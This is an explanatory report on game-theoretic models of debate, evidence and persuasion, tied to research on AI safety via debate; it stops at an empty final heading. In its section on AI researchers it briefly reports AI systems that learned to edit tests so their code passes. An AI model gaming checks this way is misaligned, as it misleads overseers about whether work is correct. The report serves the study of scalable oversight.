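# Debate before an audience as a game, and when its rules let the truth win

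## What does it mean to treat a debate as a game, and to say that truth wins?

In a debate, two parties argue opposite sides of a question before an audience that has to decide between them. Courts hear rival lawyers and expert witnesses this way, and voters hear rival candidates. Often the parties had no stake in the question until somebody assigned them a side. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the rationale that whoever argues the right side will generally have more and better arguments available. Whether those arguments win depends on who may speak and for how long, what counts as a reply, and how the audience gets from what it heard to a verdict. Economists analyse such rules with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the result of each party's choice depends on what the others choose. AI safety researchers have worked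 on the same problem since 2018, because they hope to use debates between AI systems to supervise work that people cannot check.

### Five facts and two debaters

The models differ considerably but share the same basic parts. The *state* is the full set of facts on which the right verdict depends. Two *debaters* know the state, and each wants only to win. An *audience*, which some papers call the listener, judge, principal or verifier, does not know the state and wants the right verdict. A *protocol* sets who may speak, when, and what they may say. A *decision rule* turns what the debaters said into a verdict.

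Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), in *Debates and Decisions*, combine these parts in an example small enough to work by hand, which this report uses throughout. There are five facts, numbered 1 to 5, and each favours either side 1 or side 2. All five carry equal weight, and the side with at least three of them is right. Each fact is equally likely to favour either side, independently of the rest, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely states. In the state (1,1,2,2,2), for example, facts 1 and 2 favour side 1 and the other three favour side 2, so side 2 is right. Side 1 is right in 16 of the 32 states, and in 10 of those it has three facts to side 2's two.

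Debater 1 argues for side 1 and debater 2 for side 2, whatever the state. A debater can only prove facts that favour its own side. It cannot lie, because every claim needs hard evidence, but it can withhold any fact. With unlimited time, withholding facts would do no harm, because the audience could ask debater 1 to prove three facts and decide for side 1 exactly when it succeeds. Glazer and Rubinstein make the problem difficult by allowing only two proofs in the whole debate, which can never establish a majority of five. In a later expository note, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, they defend the limit on the grounds that arguments use up resources in practice, such as the time to bring a witness or the listener's attention.

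### How the debaters play

In one decision rule that Glazer and Rubinstein examine, the five facts sit on a circle, with fact 5 next to fact 1. Both debaters name a fact at the same moment, and the audience decides for side 2 if and only if the two facts are neighbours. The rule is less arbitrary than it looks, because if many facts favour side 2, debater 2 will probably have one next to whichever fact debater 1 names.

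One debater's win is the other's loss, so if a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, the two scores always add up to zero. This makes debate a *zero-sum game*. In the state (1,1,2,2,2), debater 1 can name fact 1 or 2, and debater 2 can name fact 3, 4 or 5. The winners are as follows.

| | Debater 2 names fact 3 | Debater 2 names fact 4 | Debater 2 names fact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater 1 names fact 1 | Side 1 wins | Side 1 wins | Side 2 wins |
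| Debater 1 names fact 2 | Side 2 wins | Side 1 wins | Side 1 wins |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If debater 1 names fact 1, debater 2 wants to name fact 5. But if debater 2 names fact 5, debater 1 would rather name fact 2. Debater 2 would then prefer fact 3, and the cycle continues. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. In the equilibrium here, debater 1 tosses a coin to choose between facts 1 and 2, and debater 2 tosses a coin to choose between facts 3 and 5. Each wins half the time.

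That one half is the *value* of the game, meaning the chance of winning that debater 1 can guarantee itself, which is also the most it can get against an opponent who plays well. All Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same value. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use this property to work out a debate's value to each side without predicting which equilibrium the debaters will find. In this state, side 2 loses half the time even though it is right.

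In the state (1,1,1,2,2), debater 1 can name fact 2, whose neighbours both favour side 1, so debater 2 has no winning answer. Naming fact 2 is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is the best choice whatever debater 2 does. Debater 1 doesn't need to guess debater 2's plans or assume that debater 2 is competent.

The debaters can also speak in turn under the same decision rule. In a *leader-follower equilibrium* (also called a Stackelberg equilibrium), one player commits first, knowing that the other will see the commitment and choose its best reply. In state (1,1,2,2,2), if debater 1 leads with fact 1, debater 2 replies with fact 5; if debater 1 leads with fact 2, debater 2 replies with fact 3. Debater 1 loses either way, which is the right verdict. But if debater 2 leads, debater 1 can always reply with a fact that is not a neighbour, so the wrong side is certain to win. Whoever speaks last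 therefore wins in this state. The leader could keep its one-half chance of winning if it could commit to a coin toss and the follower learned the odds but not the result.

The choice between these solution concepts matters in practice for AI debate. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) could guarantee only that every dishonest strategy loses to some reply, chosen after that strategy is fixed. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a protocol in which honest play is dominant for both debaters, and they argue that training AI systems towards a dominant strategy is much more stable.

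### What the audience concludes from a claim

*Bayes' rule* tells an audience how far to shift its belief after new evidence. For a claim by debater 1 it reads:

P(side 1 right | claim) = P(claim | side 1 right) × P(side 1 right) / P(claim)

Suppose debater 1 proves that fact 3 favours side 1. This claim is true in 11 of the 16 states in which side 1 is right, and in half of all states. If the audience takes the claim at face value, its belief in side 1 rises from 1/2 to (11/16 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 11/16. This is *literal updating*, in which the audience uses the content of the claim and ignores why the debater chose it.

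Suppose instead the audience knows that debater 1 always names the lowest-numbered fact in its favour. Then debater 1 names fact 3 only if facts 1 and 2 both favour side 2, which happens in four states, and side 1 is right in only one of them. The audience's belief in side 1 falls to 1/4, so it reaches the opposite verdict from the same evidence. This is *strategic updating*, in which the audience also draws conclusions from what the debater left out.

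### An audience that commits, and one that does not

The neighbour rule was part of the game, and the debaters knew that the audience would apply it. In Heckett and Conitzer's model, the audience also announces its rule in advance, giving each side's probability of winning for every pair of moves. Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, describe persuasion as a leader-follower relationship with the listener as leader. An audience could instead listen first and then decide for whichever side seems more likely to be right. The two approaches can produce different verdicts, because debaters adapt to an announced rule, and the rule may then require a verdict that the audience no longer believes.

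Committing to a decision rule never hurts the audience, since it can always commit to what it would have done anyway, but it doesn't always help. Glazer and Rubinstein studied a debate in which debater 1 proves one fact and debater 2 answers with one. The best rule they found for it gives the wrong verdict in only three of the 32 states, and under that rule the only winning answer to fact 1 is fact 2. They then checked whether an audience free to change its mind would still follow the rule. If debater 2 answers fact 1 with fact 3, the audience infers that fact 2 was not available, so facts 1 and 2 both favour side 1. Side 1 is then right with probability 3/4, so the audience decides for side 1, as the rule prescribes. If debater 2 answers with fact 2, side 1 is right in only one of the five states that remain possible, so the audience decides for side 2. The audience would also follow the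 rule in the other cases, so it doesn't need to commit.

But the same game has another equilibrium, which Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural. Debater 1 names the first fact in its favour, and debater 2 answers with the next one in its own favour. The audience infers which side the skipped facts favour, counts the facts on each side, and gives ties to debater 1. This produces seven wrong verdicts. Debater 1 wins whenever fact 1 favours it, which accounts for five of the seven. So an audience that doesn't commit to a rule may end up with either the good outcome or this bad one, while announcing a rule lets it choose.

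Economists have looked for general conditions under which commitment adds nothing, mostly with a single speaker. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) proved that with one speaker and a yes-or-no decision, the listener would still want to follow every optimal rule after hearing the evidence. They suspected that this result depended on the yes-or-no decision. In *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, Sher (2011) traced it instead to concavity, a condition on the shape of the listener's utility. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) reached a similar conclusion for a listener who chooses the size of a reward, and *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) did so for a class of problems with several informed parties.

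In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) study a judge who must identify which of two speakers is an expert and which is an uninformed quack. When the expert tells the truth, the judge is right exactly when the quack loses, so the judge and the quack are in a zero-sum game. As with the coin toss above, the judge then gains nothing by going first, and her best equilibrium is as good for her as any strategy she could commit to.

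Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, constructs an exception with three possible decisions. One type of speaker could reveal itself but stays hidden, because the listener would then want to take the decision that this speaker likes least. A listener who can promise a milder response gets this speaker to reveal itself, and does better than a listener who can't.

### Three meanings of "truth wins"

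The most demanding standard is that the right side wins in every state. The neighbour rule with simultaneous speech fails it, as (1,1,2,2,2) showed.

A weaker standard is that the right side wins in most states. The neighbour rule does fairly well by this standard, because the right side wins for certain in 22 states and half the time in the other ten, so the overall chance of a wrong verdict is 5/32, or about 16%. This average hides how serious the errors are and where they occur. Glazer and Rubinstein count all errors alike, so deciding against a side that has all five facts is no worse than deciding against one that has three, whereas Heckett and Conitzer weight each error by how much it harms the audience. All the errors also occur in the same ten states, so someone who could choose which questions reach the audience could pick ones that fall in those states. Brown-Cohen and colleagues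 accept an average standard, under which every equilibrium must give correct answers to almost all questions drawn from some distribution, while Li and colleagues require a correct answer to every question.

For questions with a numerical answer, Kovařík and Carey require the verdict to lie within a stated error of the truth, whichever equilibrium the debaters play. They apply this standard state by state and also on average. Suppose the audience wants to know what share of the five facts favours side 1. In (1,1,2,2,2) the true share is 0.4. An audience that has seen facts 1, 2 and 3, and treats the other two as even bets, will estimate 0.6. If the permitted error is 0.2, the debate has succeeded, but a yes-or-no verdict based on that estimate would favour the wrong side.

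### Why AI researchers care

Developers train many AI systems on human approval. People rate what a system produces, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This stops working when people can no longer tell good output from bad. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social-science project. The project involves many decisions that could plausibly go more than one way, so even an expert would struggle to judge the result directly. Mistakes in supervision can also reinforce bad behaviour. AI systems trained on slightly misconfigured programming exercises have often learned to edit the tests so that their code passes.

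Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having AI systems help with the judging. Two systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which system said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and both systems learn by playing it repeatedly, much as programs have learned Go by playing themselves. The debates are needed only for training; afterwards the system can answer directly.

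Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the hope with a large change to software. One system writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the author traces through the function to defend it. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A human can quickly check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

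Irving and colleagues' argument depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both systems will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The five-fact example does not test this claim, because nobody in it can lie, and truth loses only because facts are selected and time is short. The AI systems, by contrast, can say anything. They may also choose their own answers, even the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

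Irving and colleagues treated the central claim as an empirical one that could hold in some settings and fail in others, though they offered an analogy with computational complexity and a small experiment with images in support. In the announcement that accompanied the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI named two other ways the plan could fail. Training might not find the best play, and the human judges might be too biased, or not clever enough, to decide correctly even after the debaters have reduced the dispute to its simplest point.

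## If claims can be proved, is competition between the two sides enough?

With unlimited time, the audience in the five-fact example could always reach the right verdict by questioning debater 1 alone. This fits poorly with a common argument for adversarial trials and a free press, that competition between interested parties brings out the truth. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, tested that argument for *verifiable claims*, which a party can make only if they are true, because the audience can check them. They found that competition is unnecessary for some audiences and insufficient for others.

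### Sceptical and naive audiences

Suppose there are five facts, only debater 1 speaks, and the audience awards side 1 compensation in proportion to the number of facts in its favour. If all five favour side 1, debater 1 proves all five. An audience that hears only four proofs therefore concludes that the remaining fact favours side 2. A debater with four favourable facts then proves all four, because the audience would otherwise conclude that it had fewer. The same reasoning, which economists call *unravelling*, applies at three, two and one, so the audience learns which side each fact favours after hearing only one debater.

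This is the most suspicious form of strategic updating, because the audience treats every silence as an admission. It also requires the audience to know that there are five facts, that debater 1 wants as much compensation as possible, and that debater 1 holds proof of every fact in its favour. Milgrom and Roberts therefore restrict the result to an audience that is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences.

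An audience that updates literally gets no such protection. If only fact 3 favours side 1 in the yes-or-no verdict, debater 1, speaking alone, proves fact 3, raises the audience's belief in side 1 to 11/16, and wins even though the other four facts are against it. But if debater 2 may also speak, it proves those four facts, and the audience only has to count the facts on each side. The audience doesn't need to interpret silences, or even know beforehand that a fifth fact exists, because the debater it favours will bring it up.

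If the audience is about to reach the wrong verdict, one debater is losing a case that it would win if the audience knew everything. That debater wants to win and can prove whatever the audience is missing, so it does. No equilibrium can therefore contain a wrong verdict. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in every state, some party wants that state to be known. Two debaters who want opposite verdicts always satisfy this condition, because the side that is right wants the state known.

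Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also protect an unsophisticated audience that is trying to advance the parties' welfare. A mistake by such an audience lowers the parties' total welfare, so at least one party is worse off and has a reason to correct it. Competition fails when the parties share an interest in silence. Two companies whose drugs have the same side effect may compete fiercely on price, but neither will mention the side effect. Buyers learn of it only if they are suspicious enough to ask why neither company has ruled it out.

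So opposed interests between the debaters can make up for an audience's lack of sophistication, but only if the debater who is right has the proof and enough time to present it. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, the two-proof limit doesn't leave enough time, and in Shin's model the debater who is right may not have the proof.

### When a debater may have no proof

In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994), an arbitrator decides how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff and must rely on what they can verify. Each party may know a lot or a little, and neither can prove how much it knows. A party can produce a document but can't prove that it has none. Unravelling then fails, because a silent party may be hiding something or may have nothing to show.

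Take a single fact that decides the case and is equally likely to favour either side. If it favours side 1, debater 1 can prove it with probability 0.9. If it favours side 2, debater 2 can prove it with probability 0.5. Nobody proves it. By Bayes' rule:

P(favours side 1 | no proof) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.1/0.6 = 1/6

Silence counts against side 1, because debater 1 would probably have had proof if side 1 were right. In legal terms, the burden of proof falls on the better-informed side. If both sides were equally well informed, silence would leave the audience's belief in side 1 at 1/2. As debater 1's chance of having proof approaches certainty, that belief after silence falls from 1/6 towards zero, and unravelling returns.

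The same numbers show how much the second debater contributes. The table gives the chance of a wrong verdict, assuming each debater proves a favourable fact whenever it can and an undecided audience tosses a coin.

| | Only debater 1 speaks | Only debater 2 speaks | Both speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal updating | 27.5% | 37.5% | 15% |
| Strategic updating | 5% | 25% | 5% |

Competition helps the literal audience a great deal. For the strategic audience, adding debater 2 changes no verdicts, because that audience already decides against side 1 whenever debater 1 offers no proof. Debater 2's evidence only makes the audience more certain. The added certainty would matter to Shin's arbitrator, who chooses an amount and not just a winner.

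With several facts, the two ways of updating can produce opposite verdicts. Suppose there are five independent facts, each with these same probabilities, and debater 1 proves two while debater 2 proves none. Side 1 is then right if at least one of the three unproved facts favours it. A literal audience treats each of those facts as equally likely to favour either side, so side 1 is right with probability 7/8. A strategic audience gives each a 1/6 chance of favouring side 1, so side 1 is right with probability 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%, and side 2 should win.

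Shin found a class of equilibria in which the arbitrator can follow a simple rule of this general kind. The arbitrator applies a single probability distribution over the possible states, with parameters that reflect doubts about how well informed each party is. In practice, though, somebody has to supply those parameters. An audience that gets them backwards, and puts the burden on side 2 in the one-fact case, raises its error rate from 5% to 25% and would do better to update literally.

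### How little proof a rival needs

The debaters so far had to prove everything they said. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, asked how much proof is needed when several informed parties speak in turn. They looked for inference rules that let the audience reach full and correct conclusions even if it knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies, and gave necessary and sufficient conditions for such rules to exist. If the audience knows only that the speakers have conflicting preferences over its decision, surprisingly little proof is needed.

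With two debaters and a yes-or-no verdict, competition is enough if, whenever one debater's claim is false, the other can prove something inconsistent with it. The audience then believes the claim unless the opponent refutes it. In the five-fact example, debater 1 claims, without proof, that three particular facts favour side 1. Debater 2 may then prove one fact. Side 2 wins if debater 2 proves that one of those three facts favours side 2, and otherwise side 1 wins.

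If side 1 is right, debater 1 names three facts that favour it, and debater 2 can't disprove any of them. If side 2 is right, at most two facts favour side 1, so any list of three contains a false entry, which debater 2 can prove false. The verdict is correct in all 32 states after at most one proof. Glazer and Rubinstein allowed two proofs and still could not do better than three wrong verdicts, because their debaters may not say anything they can't prove. An unproved claim is useful here because the opponent then knows what to disprove.

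The general proof rests on the same idea. If the audience is about to draw a mistaken conclusion, somebody gains by correcting it because the speakers' preferences conflict. The speakers need only enough evidence to rule out that mistake, whereas the argument from Milgrom and Roberts required them to be able to prove the whole state. In an earlier working paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, Lipman and Seppi gave trials, political debates, lobbying and takeover contests as examples.

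But the refuter must have the proof it needs, and Shin's problem returns if it might not. Suppose debater 2 has proof of each fact in its favour with probability only 0.5, and debater 1 doesn't know which proofs it has. If debater 1 has two good facts, it adds one false entry to its list, and half the time debater 2 can't disprove it. Over all 32 states, the chance of a wrong verdict rises from zero to about 20%. If the debaters swap roles, so that debater 2 makes the claim and debater 1, who has each proof with probability 0.9, tries to refute it, the chance is about 3%. The audience should therefore make the better-informed side the refuter. This is the same as Shin's burden of proof, because the better-informed side loses if it has nothing to show.

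### When nobody can prove anything

Economists call statements *cheap talk* if a speaker can make them without penalty whether or not they are true. Two debaters who want only to win can't tell the audience anything useful with cheap talk. Whatever the truth is, they can say the same things and want the same verdicts, so they are playing the same zero-sum game. The value of that game is side 1's chance of winning, so that chance can't depend on which side is right. Anyone who expects truth to win without verifiable claims has to explain what makes lying harder than telling the truth.

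Experts who care about more than winning can do better. In *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999), the state is a number between 0 and 1, such as the right size for a budget, and the audience wants its decision to match that number. Each expert knows the number but has a *bias*, so an expert with bias 0.1 wants a decision 0.1 above it. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the decision and the one they want.

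An expert consulted alone has a reason to exaggerate, and the audience knows it. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that such an expert can credibly reveal only which of a few intervals contains the state. When all states are equally likely, an expert with bias 0.1 can reveal only whether the state is above or below 0.3. The audience's average squared error is then about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing.

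An expert with the opposite bias now joins and speaks first. The audience adopts expert 1's figure unless expert 2 names one at least 0.2 higher, in which case it adopts expert 2's. Suppose the right number is 0.5.

- Expert 1 says 0.5. Expert 2, who would like 0.6, can accept 0.5 or push the decision to 0.7 or beyond. Neither is closer to 0.6 than the other, at best, so it may as well agree.
- Expert 1 says 0.45, hoping for a lower decision. Expert 2 can now get 0.65, which is much closer to 0.6 than 0.45 is, so it objects. Expert 1 ends up with a higher decision than the truth would have produced.

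Expert 1 therefore tells the truth. This works whenever the number is below 0.8. Above 0.8, the threatened decision would be higher than 1, which the audience would never choose, so the experts reveal only that the number lies between 0.8 and 1. Even so, the average squared error falls to about 0.0007.

Krishna and Morgan proved that full revelation is impossible in this model when each expert speaks once. In the published version, *A Model of Expertise* (2001), they added that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can achieve full revelation when the experts' biases are opposed.

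A second expert who leans the same way doesn't help. In one of their examples, experts with biases of 1/40 and 1/9 both want a higher decision, and the audience should consult only the less biased one. Its average loss is then 0.0083. If it relies on both, the loss in the best equilibrium is 0.0247, because each expert now has to allow for what the other will do with their report.

Krishna and Morgan call an expert an *extremist* if it prefers the highest (or lowest) reasonable decision whatever the state. Two extremists reveal nothing even when they are opposed, whether the audience hears them separately or together. A debater who wants only to win is an extremist, so this result agrees with the zero-sum argument above.

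Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that when a decision has more than one dimension and there are at least two experts, full revelation is generically possible, however large the conflict of interest. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, explain how this works using a policy on two issues. Expert X agrees with the audience on issue 1 but is biased on issue 2, and expert Y is the other way round. The audience follows X on issue 1 and Y on issue 2, so neither expert can influence the issue on which it would want to mislead.

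Biases rarely line up with the issues this way, but the audience can choose different axes. Suppose X exaggerates upwards by equal amounts on both issues, while Y exaggerates upwards on issue 1 and downwards by the same amount on issue 2. X recommends (6, 5) and Y recommends (5, 2). The audience knows the direction of each side's bias but not its size, so it can draw a line through each recommendation in that direction. The two lines cross at (4, 3), which is the truth. Averaging the recommendations would have given (5.5, 3.5).

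The two lines have to be different, which rules out a debate between two experts with exactly opposite biases. Both exaggerate along the same line, so the lines no longer cross at a single point. Full revelation by Battaglini's method requires experts who disagree with the audience along different lines, and opposition between the experts is not enough.

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) reopened the question of whether the result holds for more general sets of states. As Vespa and Wilson describe the problem, when the set of states has boundaries, two reports can together point to a state that doesn't exist, and full revelation may then fail. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019) reached a more encouraging result in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*. They allowed for limits on the available policies and for an audience unsure of the experts' biases, and proved that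 wherever a fully revealing equilibrium exists, there is also one in which small deviations bring only small punishments.

Real audiences struggle to combine what the two experts tell them. Vespa and Wilson ran the two-issue game in a laboratory, where the person deciding had to find one correct point among 129,600. When each expert was unbiased on one of the issues, just under a quarter of decisions were exactly right and many others were close. This success disappeared when the experimenters rotated the biases. The experts still exaggerated in the direction of their own interest, much as before, and their recommendations still contained enough information to work out the truth. But the people deciding treated each issue separately and ignored what a disagreement on one issue revealed about the other. Vespa and Wilson suggest that whoever frames a debate could help by dividing it into issues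 on which each expert has no reason to mislead.

The case in which senders can lie, but at some loss to themselves, falls between hard proof and cheap talk. In *Competition in Signaling*, Vaccari (2021) models two opposed and equally informed senders whose loss from lying grows with the size of the lie. Fully revealing equilibria exist in this model, but Vaccari argues that they are not plausible.

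### When a competitor adds no information

Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which competition suppresses evidence that the competitors would have published if they had decided together. Two drug companies each decide, before knowing the results, whether to publish a test of their own drug. Each drug works well for any given consumer with probability 0.2. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. The table shows the shares of consumers who buy from company 1 and company 2, in that order.

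| | Company 2 publishes nothing | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 publishes nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 publishes | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Both drug companies would gain if both published their test results, because cautious consumers would start buying. But silence is a dominant strategy, since each company sells more by staying silent whatever its rival does. A bad test result would lose it less cautious customers to the other drug. Neither company publishes, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise total sales, they would publish everything.

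The outcome reverses if each company can also test its rival's drug. Each would then willingly publish the other's results, and full revelation becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica capture this difference in a general condition they call *Blackwell-connected*. It requires that, whatever the others disclose, any single sender can add enough information to produce any more informative outcome that the senders could reach together. They proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for competition never to leave the audience with less information than collusion, whatever the senders want.

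To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose the senders would reveal more by colluding than they do in some equilibrium. At least one of them must prefer the collusive outcome. Under the condition, that sender could produce the extra information alone, so it would already have done so. Without the condition, senders may withhold information that they would all prefer to reveal together. In another of the paper's examples, several companies all want the public to know two facts, but would rather it knew neither than only one. If each company can reveal only one fact, all of them may stay silent.

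The debaters in the five-fact example don't satisfy this condition, because each can prove only the facts in its own favour. The truth still wins there when time is unlimited. Gentzkow and Kamenica wanted a guarantee that holds for all preferences, whereas Milgrom and Roberts' argument relies on particular ones. Two debaters in a zero-sum game also have no possible joint gain, so the drug companies' dilemma can't arise between them. It could arise if they also cared about something besides the verdict.

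The theorem also assumes that senders disclose simultaneously and at no cost, and that nobody can hide a rival's evidence among useless messages. If senders speak in turn, one may withhold evidence it would like to reveal because it expects the reply to leave it worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, senders may disclose less if they expect others to disclose more, and an extra sender can leave the audience worse off.

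Laboratory evidence is more favorable to competition. An experiment by Wu and Ye, also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, compared one sender with two competing senders who disclosed publicly and in turn. The two revealed more in total than the single sender did, and the first of them made less use of a noisy signal.

### Paying advocates to search

In all of these models, the parties get their evidence without effort. In *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), investigators have to work to find it. As Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the model, an employer can't see how hard its investigators work and can make their pay depend only on the final decision. Hiring two advocates with opposed interests is then better than hiring one unbiased investigator, because the employer either gets more information or pays less for it.

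*Sequential Advocacy* (2003) explains that a single investigator is hard to motivate to search both sides, because strong evidence for one cancels strong evidence for the other. Suppose a ministry will build a road if it sees only evidence in favour, ban the project if it sees only evidence against, and otherwise leave the matter open. An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides produces the same decision as one who didn't search, so the ministry can't reward the first without also rewarding the second. If the ministry instead pays for a definite decision, an investigator who has found evidence for the road can only lose by looking for evidence against it. With two advocates, the ministry can pay one for decisions in favour and the other for decisions against, so that each has a reason to search and neither has to undermine its own findings.

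This arrangement has a weakness if both advocates search at the same time, because what one finds affects whether the other still has a reason to keep searching. *Sequential Advocacy* therefore argues for having them search in turn.

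## How do the shared facts change after each claim, and how much depends on it?

In the five-fact example, suppose debater 1 proves that fact 1 favours side 1, and debater 2 responds by proving that fact 3 favours side 2. One audience might call this a tie, while another might wonder why debater 2 skipped fact 2 and decide for side 1. Because the same two proofs can lead to different decisions, every model of debate needs a rule for how each claim changes the *shared facts*, meaning whatever the audience and both debaters treat as established.

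### Removing possibilities

The simplest rule comes from the philosophy of language. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) represents what the parties to a conversation take for granted, their *common ground*, as the set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, that fit what they have accepted so far. Accepting a claim removes the worlds in which it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), two friends agree that the day will be dry but haven't settled whether it will be warm enough to swim. One reads out a forecast of 24°C, which removes the worlds with a cold afternoon.

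In the five-fact example the worlds are the 32 states. Debater 1's proof removes the 16 in which fact 1 favours side 2, and debater 2's proof removes half of the rest. Eight states remain, all of the form (1,?,2,?,?).

For Stalnaker, to accept something is to treat it as true for the purposes of the conversation, which doesn't require believing it. A juror, for example, can accept that a defendant is innocent without believing it. A claim is common ground if everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. In a debate, the opponent usually refuses to accept the speaker's claim, but the common ground still changes because everyone now knows that the speaker made it.

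Economic models of verifiable claims can assume that claims are accepted, because nobody can reasonably reject a proof. But many claims in an ordinary debate come without proof, and at first such a claim establishes only that somebody made it.

### Taking the content at face value

To reach a verdict, the audience also has to know how likely each of the eight remaining states is. Under literal updating, it applies Bayes' rule only to the content of the two claims. The eight states were equally likely at the start, so they still are. Side 1 is right in the four states where at least two of facts 2, 4 and 5 favour it, so the probability that it is right is 1/2.

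When a claim is evidence but not proof, updating by Bayes' rule changes the probability of each state without ruling any out. Kovařík and Carey analysed a debate of this kind, in which the pieces of evidence are independent once the right answer is fixed. Suppose each witness is right 80% of the time and the witnesses make their mistakes independently. Each witness for side 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each witness against divides them by 4. From even odds, two witnesses for side 1 and one against give 4 to 1, or 80%. Each debater does best by presenting its strongest evidence. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the result, so neither debater gains by going last.

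The order of arguments can matter if the debaters care about more than the verdict. In *Effective Persuasion*, Chen and Olszewski studied debaters who care how far the audience's belief ends up from where it started. Each further gain or loss matters less to these debaters than the one before, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Under these conditions, the debater who begins should present weaker arguments first, and the second debater should answer weak arguments with weak ones and strong arguments with strong ones. This result may apply to a politician whose support rises and falls with opinion, but it doesn't apply to a debater who cares only about winning, whatever the margin.

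Literal updating can be wrong even when the debater has no clever plan. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that their judge ignores the possibility that debaters select evidence strategically. Suppose debater 1 picks a fact at random from those in its favour and proves it. A literal audience raises its belief in side 1 from 1/2 to 11/16, or about 69%. But debater 1 can prove something unless all five facts are against it, so its success rules out only one of the 32 possible states. Side 1 is right in 16 of the other 31, so the audience's belief should rise only to about 52%. 11/16 would be correct if the audience, instead of the debater, had picked the fact and then asked which side it favoured.

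### Treating the choice as evidence

Under strategic updating, the audience considers what each debater would have said in each state. Suppose everybody expects the debaters to name their favourable facts in order, as in the equilibrium with seven wrong verdicts. If debater 2 answers fact 1 with fact 3, the audience infers that fact 2 favours side 1. This leaves four of the eight states, those of the form (1,1,2,?,?). Side 1 needs only one of the last two facts, so it is right in three of the four states, and its probability is 3/4.

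The audience's inference depends on what it expects of the debaters. The table gives the probability that side 1 is right after debater 1 has proved fact 1, for each possible answer. The last row uses the strategies that go with Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule for this debate.

| What the audience assumes | Answer: fact 2 | Answer: fact 3 | Answer: fact 4 | Answer: fact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
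| Nothing (literal updating) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each debater names its next favourable fact | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Debaters play to win under the best rule | 1/5 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |

To a literal audience, one proof from each side cancels out, so the audience has to toss a coin unless one debater has nothing to prove. It is wrong 47% of the time, compared with 22% for an audience that expects the facts in order and 9% under the best rule. The debaters have the same facts and the same two proofs in all three cases, so the improvement comes entirely from how the audience interprets the proofs.

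But the expected order must itself be common ground. If debater 2 doesn't know it, they might answer with fact 3 in the state (1,2,2,2,2). The audience would then infer that fact 2 favours side 1 and put side 1's chances at 3/4, even though four of the five facts are against that side. Strategic updating can therefore penalise a debater for not knowing a convention, which literal updating never does.

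### The same inference with one speaker

Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, studied a single party who can prove some but not all of its information. They showed that limiting the party's choice of what to disclose sometimes makes the disclosure more informative.

Glazer and Rubinstein describe one version of the model, in which a speaker sees several signals but can show the audience only one. The speaker wants the audience to believe that the answer is "high". The best rule for the audience ranks the signals, even though all are equally reliable. If the speaker shows the third signal, the audience concludes that the first and second both pointed to "low".

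Suppose there are three witnesses, each right 80% of the time, and the two answers are equally likely at the start. The audience's belief in "high" then depends on which witness the speaker presents:

- Witness 1: 80%.
- Witness 2: 50%, because witness 1 must have said "low" and the two cancel out.
- Witness 3: 20%.
- Nobody: about 1.5%, because all three must have said "low".

The speaker does best by presenting the highest-ranked witness who helps its case, as the audience expects, so no one has to enforce the ranking. Without a ranking, the speaker could present any helpful witness, and the audience would learn only that at least one of the three had said "high", so its belief would be 67% whichever witness appeared. On average, the audience gives the false answer a probability of 27% with the ranking and 33% without it.

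### Do people reason this way?

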